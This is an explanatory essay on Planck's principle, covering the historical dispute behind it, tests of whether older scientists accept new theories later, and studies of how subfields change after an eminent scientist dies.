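# Planck's principle and intellectual entrenchment over long research careers

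## Planck's principle and the claims inside it

Planck's principle is the view that scientific change comes mainly from one generation replacing another, not from scientists changing their minds. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), who began quantum theory in 1900 and stated the idea in one sentence of a short memoir late in life. Many people know it as "science advances one funeral at a time", a shorter version that Planck did not write. If the principle is right, the length of research careers limits how fast a field can correct its mistakes.

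### The dispute behind the remark

Planck (1949) wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth wins because its "opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", rather than by persuading those opponents. The German is less blunt because it uses the verb *pflegt*, which makes the sentence a claim about what usually happens. The translator dropped that verb; *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, from Today in Science History, prints both versions. In a second wording, reproduced by the history of mathematics archive MacTutor, Planck also left room for exceptions, writing that it "rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul".

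The remark comes at the end of a story about heat. In his doctoral dissertation, finished at Munich in 1879, Planck took up Rudolf Clausius's statement of the second law of thermodynamics, that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Planck's version was that nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat. He measured this irreversibility with Clausius's entropy, whose total over all the bodies involved increases in every natural process. Planck rejected the comparison, made by most physicists of the time, between heat passing from a high to a low temperature and a weight sinking. Without friction, a sinking weight can lift an equal weight by the same distance, but heat that has flowed into a cold body cannot return without some other lasting change in the world.

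The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm built the comparison into a general programme called energetics. Its second principle held that heat was perfectly analogous to the sinking weight. Its supporters concluded that irreversibility was not essential to the second law. They also disputed the existence of an absolute zero of temperature, arguing that only differences in temperature can be measured, as with height. Planck recalled that his arguments "fell on deaf ears", which he attributed to the authority of Ostwald, Helm and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach.

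The way the dispute ended fits the moral poorly, because arguments changed some physicists' minds. By Planck's own account, physicists came to accept irreversibility because of Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained heat by the motion of atoms. Boltzmann found a function of the state of a gas that decreases with time, so its negative behaves like entropy. Planck called his own part in the victory superfluous, but Albert Einstein, in *Max Planck as Scientist* (1913), judged that Planck's 1896 paper against energetics had undoubtedly influenced people working in the area.

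They eventually persuaded the chief opponent, Ostwald, too. Deltete (1999), in *Helm and Boltzmann*, reports that a debate at Lübeck in 1895 slowed energetics without ending it, that the programme still had supporters in 1904, and that Ostwald abandoned it in 1908. Mach then began to defend it for the first time. Ostwald was in his mid-fifties when he changed his mind, and he lived until 1932. Boltzmann, who won the argument, had died in 1906. Boltzmann was born in 1844 and was older than both Helm and Ostwald, so the dispute was not between a younger generation and an older one.

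Planck was a convert as well. He admitted that during the quarrel he had been "to a certain extent even hostile" to the atomic theory, because he held the increase of entropy to be a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a law of probability. In 1900, at 42, he needed a physical meaning for a formula he had found for the spectrum of heat radiation, and he got it from Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the lesson Planck drew from it, though this does not refute a claim about what usually happens.

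### How the remark spread

Planck's remark reached a wide readership through Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which is among the most cited academic books of all time according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a concrete scientific achievement, with its laws, applications and instruments, that a research community takes as the model for further work. Normal science is research that follows such a model and solves the puzzles it leaves open.

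Kuhn quoted Planck next to Charles Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists of his theory of evolution and put his hopes in young ones. Kuhn added that Copernicus's astronomy made few converts for almost a century after his death, and that the chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion. Philosophers have often cited the passage as a sign that revolutions in science are not rational. But on the next page Kuhn wrote that although some older scientists may resist indefinitely, most "can be reached in one way or another". In one of his examples, Siméon Poisson, at first an opponent of the wave theory of light, showed that Augustin Fresnel's version of it implied a bright spot in the middle of a disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. Fresnel then demonstrated the spot, and French resistance to the theory collapsed.

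So Kuhn thought that persuasion converts most scientists to a new paradigm, and deaths remove the last few hold-outs. He also denied that lifelong resistance breaks any scientific standard, because resisters are confident that the old paradigm will solve its remaining problems, and normal science depends on that same confidence.

The wording about funerals came from the economist Paul Samuelson. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traced the phrase to 1975, when Samuelson used it and credited Planck. The 1976 edition of Samuelson's textbook *Economics* includes the words "funeral by funeral, science progressed" in a passage on the Keynesian revolution. That passage also refers to Kuhn and does not appear in the 1970 edition. Samuelson's phrase keeps the death of opponents but omits the other process Planck named, the schooling of newcomers who meet the idea from the start.

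People now often attribute the short form to Planck, as in a forum post titled *Science advances one funeral at a time*. They also use it as a label for research on rather different questions. For example, Chemistry World's *Science really does advance one funeral at a time, study suggests* told readers that Planck had been right, based on a study of who publishes in a field after a star scientist dies. The study did not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

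### Four claims

Someone who repeats Planck's remark may have any of these in mind:

- Older scientists accept new theories later than younger scientists do.
- Fields change by replacement more than by conversion. In conversion, the members of a field change their minds. In replacement, members leave and others with different views join.
- Eminent scientists keep rival work out of their field while they are active, for instance through their influence over journals, posts and prizes.
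- Older scientists produce less new work themselves.

Planck's memoir covers some of these claims but not others. He suspected obstruction when he entered a competition at Göttingen with an essay on the nature of energy. The faculty gave him second prize and awarded no first prize. The judges objected to his remarks on a law due to Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's own professor of physics. Weber was in open dispute with Hermann von Helmholtz, and Planck had taken Helmholtz's side. Planck also says that advancing age reduced his direct part in research. He says nothing about whether older physicists were slower than younger ones to give up energetics.

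One of these claims can be true while the others are false. In an imaginary field of a hundred scientists, half of them over fifty, the younger half accept a new theory after two years and the older half after eight. Nobody leaves the field or obstructs the theory, and everyone publishes at the same rate. Older scientists in this field are slower to accept the theory, but the other claims on the list are false.

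In another version of the story, nobody is ever persuaded. The original members, young and old alike, leave for jobs in industry, and people of all ages who already hold the theory arrive from a neighbouring field. The change then comes entirely from replacement, and age plays no part. Alternatively, a celebrated 40-year-old edits the only journal and refuses every paper on the theory for nine years. When the editor steps down, the papers appear and members of every age accept them at once, so obstruction is followed by conversion. In a final version, everyone accepts the theory in its first year, with no departures and no obstruction, but members over fifty publish half as much as the others, so only the claim about output is true.

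Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Tests of theory acceptance compare the dates at which scientists of different ages took up an idea, and they can find an age difference or none in a field where eminent people block their rivals. Counts of papers by scientists' age do not measure what those scientists believe.

### Entrenchment and what resembles it

Most uses of the principle rest on a suspicion that long experience makes individual minds rigid. Entrenchment here means holding to a theory, method or problem more firmly than the evidence warrants because of one's own past work or position. Both conditions are necessary, since a scientist can be overconfident for reasons unrelated to a career, and one with a large career at stake can still be right.

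Ignorance of new work, reasoned disagreement and loss of ability are all easily mistaken for entrenchment. Planck thought Helmholtz had probably never read his dissertation, a kind of ignorance that reading can in principle cure. Gustav Kirchhoff knew what the dissertation contained and rejected it, arguing that entropy can be measured only through a reversible process and so does not apply to irreversible ones. He was mistaken, but his reason came from physics, and such disagreement is a normal part of science. Loss of ability also differs from entrenchment, because a scientist may stop contributing to a subject and still follow it with an open mind. Planck took no active part in the new methods of quantum theory that Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger developed, but he welcomed them.

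Planck himself is one of the harder cases. After 1900 he spent years trying to fit his new constant, the quantum of action, into classical physics. Many colleagues saw this as close to tragic, but Planck disagreed, saying the failures had taught him how much of the old theory would have to go. An observer in, say, 1905 would have struggled to tell whether this was entrenchment or reasonable persistence. Reasonable persistence means holding to an established view because the total evidence still favours it, or because pursuing it still serves inquiry.

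The ideal test would compare the scientist with someone who has the same evidence and skill but no earlier work to protect. Any difference in their confidence would be a fair measure of entrenchment. Researchers seldom have such a pair, so they tend to use age instead. Age is a poor substitute because older scientists may also read less, have declining ability, or accurately remember earlier ideas that failed.

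### Age, cohort and period

"Older" can refer to chronological age, the years since birth, or career age, the years since a scientist's first publication. Two 60-year-olds who first published at 25 and 40 have career ages of 35 and 20. The distinction is useful because declining physical health should follow chronological age, while attachment to one's own past work should follow career age more closely.

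Cohort and period effects also get mixed up with both. A cohort is the group of scientists who were born, or entered a field, at about the same time, and who therefore learned much the same theories and methods as students. A period effect is something that acts on everyone at a given date, whatever their age, such as a war, a jump in funding or the arrival of computers.

A scientist aged 60 in 1970 and another aged 60 in 2010 are the same age, so age cannot explain any difference between them. But the first was born in 1910 and the second in 1950. If the later scientist accepts new theories faster, the cause might be an education in the 1970s instead of the 1930s, or new results might have reached everybody sooner in 2010. Other comparisons also leave two possible causes. Comparing the 60-year-old of 1970 with a 30-year-old of 1970 holds the period fixed, but the two differ in age and birth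 cohort. Following the scientist born in 1950 from 1980 to 2010 holds the cohort fixed, but age and period change together.

More data of the same sort will not help, because the three quantities obey an exact equation:

age = current year − birth year

If the delay before scientists accept a theory grows by 0.1 years for each year of age, and nothing else matters, a 60-year-old takes six years longer than the baseline. The delays would be the same if age had no effect but each later calendar year added 0.1 years and each later year of birth subtracted 0.1. For a 60-year-old in 1970, the added delay would be 0.1 × (1970 − 1910), or six years, and for a 60-year-old in 2010 it would be 0.1 × (2010 − 1950), also six. The two accounts agree for every person at every date, even though only the first attributes the added delay to ageing. Career age has the same problem, with the year of first publication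 in place of the year of birth.

No dataset can separate straight-line trends due to age, cohort and calendar year. Sudden changes are easier to attribute. If every cohort slows down sharply at 55, whatever the calendar year, age is the natural explanation. Without such a change, a study has to either make an outside assumption, for instance that cohort makes no difference, or measure the suspected cause directly, such as what each scientist learned as a student.

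This problem becomes practical for emulated researchers, who are still hypothetical. An emulation is a person's mind run as software, by simulating the brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. A subjective year is a year as the emulation experiences it, which may take much less than a year of outside time. An emulated scientist could gain fifty years of career age in one calendar year, with no ageing body and no retirement, a combination no human career has had. Some proposals would run emulated researchers for subjective decades or longer on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Would such researchers become entrenched, and if so, what could do for them what new generations do for human science?

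## Whether older scientists accept new theories later

Scientists complained about their elders' stubbornness long before anyone tried to measure it. Nintil's *Age and science* collects several of these complaints, including a suggestion by Thomas Huxley, Darwin's ally, to strangle men of science on their sixtieth birthday, before age made them resist new truths. The sociologist Bernard Barber made resistance a subject for research with his 1961 article in *Science*, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*. According to its subtitle, scholars had paid far more attention to religious and ideological resistance to discoveries than to resistance from scientists. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) wrote in a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery* that he had long been interested in the topic, since at least Barber's article.

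Barber studied historical episodes and found that age was only one cause of resistance. He thought it acted mostly indirectly, because older scientists are more likely to have settled theories and methods, high standing, a specialism, and ties to a particular school of thought.

The usual examples of scientists who resisted a new theory are Priestley, the zoologist Louis Agassiz, who never accepted evolution, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who never accepted continental drift. These cases show that resistance happens, but not how common it is at each age. Nobody keeps a similar list of the older chemists, naturalists and geologists who readily accepted new theories, or of the young ones who did not.

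The old age of a dying theory's last supporters is also weak evidence that older scientists are slower to give up a theory. Suppose that teachers stop teaching a theory in 1860, and its supporters then abandon it at random, regardless of age. If its youngest supporters were 20 in 1860, every supporter left in 1900 would be at least 60, even though age had no effect on who gave it up.

Individual cases can be found that go against Planck's principle. In 1910 Planck ranked the current views on heat radiation by how conservative they were, placing his own in the middle and that of the British physicist James Jeans at the conservative end. Jeans wanted to keep the equipartition theorem of classical physics, which divides energy equally among all the ways a system can move. The theorem gives the wrong spectrum for heat radiation, but Jeans argued that the radiation had never reached true equilibrium.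 He was defending the older theory although he was about nineteen years younger than Planck. He then changed sides, and by 1914 was arguing for the quantum theory in print. Geoffrey Gorham examined the episode in *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991). It contradicts the principle in two ways, since the opponent was young and was also persuaded, but it is only one selected case.

### Darwin's theory and cliometrics

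The historian John Blackmore asked the question in the title of a three-page note, *Is Planck's "Principle" True?* (1978). That November, the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, published a statistical test of the principle in *Science*. They studied British scientists who were adults when Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and asked when each came to accept that species evolve.

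Age was a minor factor. The sociologist Peter Messeri, reviewing the result in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), called it weak support for Planck's principle. The small minority who still held out against evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it by then. But among the majority who had accepted it, a scientist's age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so.

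The economists Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker returned to the same episode in 1995. According to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance. "No influence" is probably too strong for a sample of that size. As a rough guide, even with no true correlation between age and acceptance, samples of 78 would often show correlations as large as 0.2 in either direction by chance. A real correlation of 0.2, which would account for about 4% of the variation, could easily go undetected.

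In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, Diamond (1980) examined a newer dispute. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history, divided economic historians in the 1960s and 1970s. Diamond classified 117 people as cliometricians or non-cliometricians and recorded when they were born and when they received their doctorates. Those born later were more likely to be cliometricians. The effect was statistically significant, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance.

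That figure is easy to misread as showing that age hardly matters. Imagine a field in which half the members accept a new method, and in which belonging to the older or younger half explains 9% of the variance. The correlation is then 0.3, and 65% of the younger half accept the method against 35% of the older half. Anyone who tried to guess a particular scientist's view from their age would often be wrong, yet the gap between the two halves is considerable. An effect of this size could matter to a department deciding whom to hire, and it would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained. (Diamond's own percentage comes from a model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which "variance explained" is only an analogy, so the conversion is approximate.)

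Using cliometrics is also an imperfect measure of open-mindedness, because it required a good deal of statistics, which economic historians born in 1940 were more likely to have learned as students than those born in 1910. An older historian might have thought the method excellent but lacked the training to use it. Diamond sampled economic historians at a single date, so he could not separate the effect of age from that of cohort.

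Diamond also mentions less successful attempts to test the principle. One used the theory of marginal utility, which holds that the value of a good depends on the benefit of one more unit of it. The sample was small, and it was hard to determine when each economist accepted the theory. The eventual supporters had also been only 4 to 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the test could reveal little about older economists. The economist David Levy examined the wage-push theory of inflation and found evidence against Planck's principle, in unpublished work that Diamond considered statistically sophisticated.

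### When older scientists go first

Messeri suspected that researchers were getting weak results because they treated the effect of age as constant. Gilman McCann's earlier study of the Chemical Revolution had suggested that the effect changes as a theory spreads. McCann found that in chemical papers written between 1760 and 1795, older authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory less than younger ones did. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. The gap in favor of younger authors appeared only after 1785, when conversion was well under way.

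Messeri attributed this pattern to risk. Supporting a theory that most colleagues consider absurd can damage a career, and established scientists can bear the damage better than those looking for a post. The first supporters of a controversial theory should therefore tend to be in mid-career or later. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists should convert faster because they have less invested in the old view.

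Messeri tested this prediction using the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle. The theory replaced the belief that continents do not move sideways. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were active in relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s, and identified the year each began research based on a mobile crust. Messeri also allowed for differences in eminence and research interests.

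Scientists who adopted the new programme by 1963 were, on average, nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and the gap was twenty-three years for those who adopted it in 1964. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries about the sea floor, the Earth's magnetic field and earthquakes persuaded many geologists. The gap then narrowed, and eventually the adopters were the younger group.

Only a small number of people adopted the theory before 1966, so the exact figures of nineteen and twenty-three years are unreliable. The reversal is more interesting, because Messeri had a reason to expect it before looking at the geologists. It would also explain why other tests find so little effect of age. If older scientists lead early in a dispute and lag later, a study that combines all the years could report almost no effect, even though age mattered throughout.

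### Neural networks before and after 2012

The history of neural networks fits Messeri's explanation less well. A neural network is a computing system of many simple connected units that learns from data instead of following a program written for the task. In the 1960s leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) judged the approach fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide were working on it. It became respectable in the 1980s. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed people who had published on the subject in 1988 and 1989, and 720 (38%) replied.

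Rappa and Debackere labelled as pioneers the quarter of respondents who had entered the field before it was widely accepted. Among the 377 academics in their main comparison, nearly 70% of the pioneers had entered the field as students, against about 54% of the later entrants. On Messeri's reasoning, the pioneers should have been the more senior group. Rappa and Debackere offer the opposite account of risk, in which professors have reputations to lose, while a student who fails at an unpromising topic still learns from it.

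Both accounts of risk are plausible, and they may differ because the people studied faced different choices. A student has to choose some topic, and did not have to abandon anything to choose neural networks. A young geologist who publicly supported continental drift in 1963 was contradicting the people who would decide on their next job. Also, one study dates when people already in a field changed theories, while the other counts who entered a field early.

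Rappa and Debackere point out a weakness in their own comparison. Pioneers who had finished their degrees were about ten years older at entry than the student pioneers, so more of them might have retired before the 1990 survey. The sample had 95 academic pioneers, of whom about 66 had started as students and 29 after graduating. If no student pioneers had left, the original group would have needed about 56 graduate pioneers for students to make up 54% of it, the share that would remove the whole difference. Nearly half of those graduates would then have had to leave before the survey. Departures on that scale are possible over a couple of decades, but the imbalance between the two groups would have to be extreme.

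Students and graduates also gave similar reasons for entering. In both groups, pioneers cared more than later entrants about the intellectual appeal of the subject and less about the opinions of leading researchers. Whatever made someone a pioneer seems to have been present early in their career and did not depend much on being a student.

A second episode in the same field began in December 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet greatly reduced the error rate in recognising objects in photographs. Within a few years, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, displaced much of the statistical work that had filled the leading machine-learning conferences. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two of those conferences between 2003 and 2012. On average, they had been publishing for over a decade when deep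 learning took off. Software scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the titles and abstracts of their new papers with those of their earlier ones, with higher scores for closer resemblance.

Success predicted persistence better than age did. Each additional paper a researcher published in one year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher the next year. The average score was around 41. Bao and colleagues also split the researchers who were still publishing after 2013 into a more persistent half, who stayed closer to their old work, and a less persistent half. In this large sample, the more persistent half had been more productive before 2013, by 0.45 standard deviations, and had worked longer with the same co-authors. Their career age was slightly lower, by 0.07 standard deviations.

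This is the largest of the tests, but it measures persistence, which is not the same as rejecting deep learning. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning had slightly higher persistence scores because they had less need to change direction. Someone could also change topic every year without ever taking up the new methods. The study is therefore better evidence about which researchers change direction than about what they believe. On changing direction, it agrees with Barber that a researcher's position matters more than their years.

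In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research ideas, including ideas generated by AI, and reported whether they would pursue them. Senior scientists were willing to adopt fewer of the AI ideas than junior scientists were, and senior social scientists accounted for most of the apparent resistance to AI in their fields. Scientists of all ranks preferred ideas that resembled their own work. Doubts about AI as a source might explain the difference by seniority just as well as a general dislike of new ideas, and scientists could say they would pursue an idea without committing to it.

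### What the tests can miss

Researchers who study acceptance mostly have to rely on what scientists published, because private beliefs are rarely recorded. How long scientists wait to publish a change of mind may depend on their age. If Messeri is right about risk, some young geologists could have believed in 1963 that continents move and kept quiet until it was safe to say so. The nineteen-year gap would then partly reflect differences in willingness to publish, and young geologists might have been persuaded as early as their seniors.

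Historians can also miss an effect of age when some scientists never state their views. Take a made-up field with 40 older and 40 younger scientists. Among the older ones, 20 publicly accept a theory, 5 reject it and 15 never say. Among the younger ones, 32 accept it, 4 reject it and 4 never say. A historian who counts only stated opinions will find acceptance rates of 80% and 89%, a difference small enough to dismiss. If everyone who stayed silent was in fact unpersuaded, the true rates were 50% and 80%. The count could instead overstate the effect of age if the silent older scientists accepted the theory and saw no need to write about it.

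Nearly all the theories in these tests were also eventually accepted, so a delay among older scientists does not by itself measure entrenchment. If older scientists were slower to accept every new theory, good or bad, these tests would record the times their caution was mistaken and omit the times it was justified. Boltzmann, for example, was older than the leaders of energetics and opposed their programme, which turned out to be wrong, but a study of when scientists accepted successful theories would leave out his case.

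Studying famous theories may also make older scientists look more flexible than they usually are. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories, citing the two studies of Darwinism as well as Gorham's article. But they add that such theories are rare, and that resisting one has serious consequences once it has emerged. A scientist can ignore an ordinary new method for years with much milder consequences, and studies of Darwinism and plate tectonics provide little evidence about such cases.

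*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, which tests the principle on fiction, cites a review in which Jones and colleagues called the evidence "more generally mixed". That is fair if the evidence includes studies of obstruction and of who produces new work, but the results on acceptance alone are more consistent than the phrase implies. Where a test finds that older scientists are slower to accept a theory, the effect is modest. Age explains less than a tenth of the variation for cliometrics, and for Darwin's theory the effect shows up mainly among the few who held out longest. Early in a risky dispute, older scientists may even accept the new theory sooner. With samples of around a hundred people, these studies could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have shown it if most older scientists were refusing theories that most younger ones accepted.

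### How much replacement could explain

Even a large effect of age would not show that fields change by replacement, because older scientists may accept a theory late but still accept it. Replacement can also change only a limited share of a field in a given time. If 3% of a field's members leave each year at random, the average career lasts about 33 years. If the same number of newcomers replace them, then after ten years about 74% of the original members remain (0.97¹⁰), and newcomers make up the other 26% of the field.

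Suppose also that nobody accepts a new theory at the start and that 75% of the field accept it ten years later. Even if every newcomer arrives as a supporter, newcomers supply only 26 of those 75 percentage points. At least 49 points must come from original members who changed their minds, which is about two-thirds of the original members still in the field. In general, if a share *A* of the field accepts the theory after *t* years and a share *q* leaves each year, then:

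least share converted = *A* − 1 + (1 − *q*)ᵗ

The result is a minimum, because some newcomers will have arrived as opponents and changed their minds later. It depends heavily on the rate of turnover:

| Share leaving each year | Share of field replaced after ten years | Least conversion if 75% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 49 points |
| 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 10% | 65% | 10 points |

For acceptance to reach 75% in ten years through replacement alone, about 13% of the field would have to leave each year. If 3% left each year, it would take about 46 years.

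Darwinism reportedly spread much too fast for turnover among scientists to explain it. Messeri describes the British scientists who still rejected evolution after 1869 as a small minority of the sample, so 75% acceptance in ten years is, if anything, a cautious figure. The scientists in the sample were already adults when Darwin's book appeared, and few of them believed in evolution before then, so most of those who accepted it by 1869 had changed their minds. Because the sample excludes people who entered science in the 1860s, it cannot show exactly how much of the change across the whole profession came from conversion and how much from turnover, but at any plausible rate of turnover, conversion accounted for more of the change.

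Scientists accepted other famous theories about as quickly. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who argues that good arguments persuade the vast majority of scientists, points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. If 3% of earth scientists left the field each year, 31% would have left in that time. Chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years once it covered the main facts. Messeri concluded from the historical record that scientists usually adopt even revolutionary theories in less time than one generation takes to replace another.

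How long scientists take to accept a theory, however, depends heavily on the starting date and on which part of the theory is counted. British scientists quickly accepted that species evolve, but many biologists doubted Darwin's explanation, natural selection, until the 1930s or later. By then everyone who had been a working scientist in 1859 had died or retired, but genetics had also supplied new evidence, so the long delay does not prove that natural selection was accepted because older scientists died.

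Fields that grow quickly are another exception, because newcomers can outnumber the original members without anyone leaving. Neural network research grew from a few hundred people to several thousand by the end of the 1980s, so most of its members in 1990 must have been newcomers. But Rappa and Debackere found that nearly half of the later academic entrants they surveyed had already finished their degrees when they joined, at an average age of 37. Many of them were changing direction in the middle of a career, so a field's newcomers can include established scientists who converted to it.

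The researchers who leave a field are not always its older members. Of the researchers Bao and colleagues tracked, 1,398 published at the two conferences in 2012 and 588 did in 2015. Those who disappeared tended to be less productive and slightly younger in career age than those who stayed. Planck's principle requires the opponents of a new theory to be the ones who leave, but turnover in this field removed more junior researchers than senior ones.

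The earth sciences offer the best comparison of conversion and replacement, because the field went through both at different times. Geologists attacked Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s, and most earth scientists still rejected large sideways movements of the crust forty years later. At a turnover of 3% a year, about 70% of the profession would have been replaced in that time, yet opinion hardly moved, because the newcomers learned from their teachers that continents stay where they are. After the evidence of 1966 and 1967, the great majority accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s. Only about 14% of the profession would have left in five years, so most of those who accepted the theory must have been working geologists who had previously believed, or at least taught, the opposite.

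## What happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies

Tests of theory acceptance would miss an eminent scientist who kept a method out of a small field for years without publicly arguing against it. Such obstruction is hard to study while the scientist is alive, because nobody can observe the same field without them. Several economists have therefore studied what changes in a field when an eminent scientist dies while still working.

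### What coauthors lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang used deaths to measure how much scientists gain from an eminent colleague. Among 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, they found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. These 112 had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties. The economists matched nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

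After an eminent scientist died, their coauthors published about 8% less than a comparison group, with papers in highly cited journals counted more heavily. Part of the decline occurred because the coauthors could no longer start new papers with the scientist, but their output still fell by about 5% when joint papers were excluded. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

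Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors mainly missed a source of ideas, though they could not rule out some kinds of patronage, such as the star's influence over journal editors. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most, while those at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Losses were larger when the star's work was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. If the coauthors had mainly lost a patron, the losses should have been greatest when the star had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, or when the coauthor was a former student of the star, but they were not.

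This evidence suggests that an eminent scientist's death sets research back, at least among the people closest to the scientist. The paper nevertheless ends with the saying that science advances one funeral at a time, suggesting that other groups might expand as the dead scientist's circle shrinks. That was a guess, because the economists had data only on coauthors.

### Subfields with and without their star

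In a 2019 study, Azoulay and colleagues looked for people who worked on the same problems as an eminent scientist but had never worked with that scientist. They started from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified by having large grants, many citations or patents, membership of a national academy, or awards for promising researchers earlier in their careers. Of the scientists on the list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61 (range 34 to 91). About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly.

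The economists defined subfields by the content of papers. They started with every paper on which the star was last author in the final five years of life, because the last author in the life sciences is usually the head of the laboratory. For each one, they found the most similar papers with an algorithm run by PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. The algorithm compares words in titles and abstracts, and subject keywords that professional indexers assign. It doesn't use citations or coauthorship, so a subfield can include scientists who never cited the star.

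Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in those five years and so contributed 12 subfields. For one of those papers, a 1998 article in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. The subfields are very small, averaging about 76 papers when the star died, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers.

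The 452 deaths affected 3,076 subfields. For comparison, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who remained alive. The two papers also needed similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, also in *Science* in 1998. The economists applied the algorithm to all the matching papers and got 31,142 control subfields.

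The comparison itself is called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in the affected subfields and compares it with the change in the controls over the same years. With made-up figures for papers per year by people who never worked with the star:

| | Before the death | After the death | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield whose star died | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Control subfields | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

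After the death, the affected subfield's output fell by one paper a year, while the controls' output fell by two, so the affected subfield produced one more paper a year than expected. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this gain and suggest that the death reduced output. The affected subfield kept 90% of its earlier output and the controls kept 80%, and 0.90 ÷ 0.80 is 1.125, a rise of 12.5% relative to the controls. The method assumes that without the death both kinds of subfield would have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups followed similar paths in the years before the death.

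The real analysis works the same way but also adjusts for calendar year and the age of the subfield. It produces a coefficient β for a star's death, and the percentage change is e^β − 1. For papers by non-collaborators, β is 0.082, which gives a rise of about 8.6%.

Both subfields in the made-up example shrink, as most of the real ones did. Activity peaked about two years before the death in both affected and control subfields, partly because the algorithm tends to pick papers published close in time to the one it starts from. After the death, papers by non-collaborators declined more slowly in the affected subfields than in the controls. By a "surge" of outside work, the economists therefore mean more papers than expected from the controls, though the number may still have fallen since before the death.

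### Who publishes after the death

Papers by the star's collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever written a paper with the star, fell by about 21% relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. All these figures exclude the star's own papers. Grants changed in much the same way. Both effects grew with time, and after five years the increase in papers by non-collaborators had offset the decline in papers by collaborators.

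The 21% fall is much larger than the 8% fall in the earlier study because it covers only papers in the star's subfields, whereas the 8% figure covers everything a coauthor published. Some collaborators probably moved to other topics after the death instead of publishing less.

In absolute terms, the outsiders' contribution is modest. The average subfield received about 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators, so an 8.6% increase is one extra paper every three or four years. Each star had about seven subfields on average, so that is roughly two extra papers a year per death.

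The extra papers were, however, cited unusually often. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations among all papers published in the same year:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

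The changes in the three lowest groups are too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for the top 1% is striking, but it starts from a low base, since the average affected subfield had accumulated only about 1.3 such papers when its star died. Citations are also an imperfect sign of quality here, because an outsider who links a subfield to a larger one can be cited by more people.

The newcomers wrote about the subfield's central topics but cited different literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited some did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16%, twice as much as those that did. The growth also came from papers whose references were mostly recent.

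About half of the papers by non-collaborators came from people who had not published in the subfield before. People with little or no record there account for the growth, rather than established rivals within the subfield. Most of the newcomers were experienced scientists from elsewhere, and only about 1% of papers came from people publishing for the first time. The newcomers did not publish more in total after the star's death, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects.

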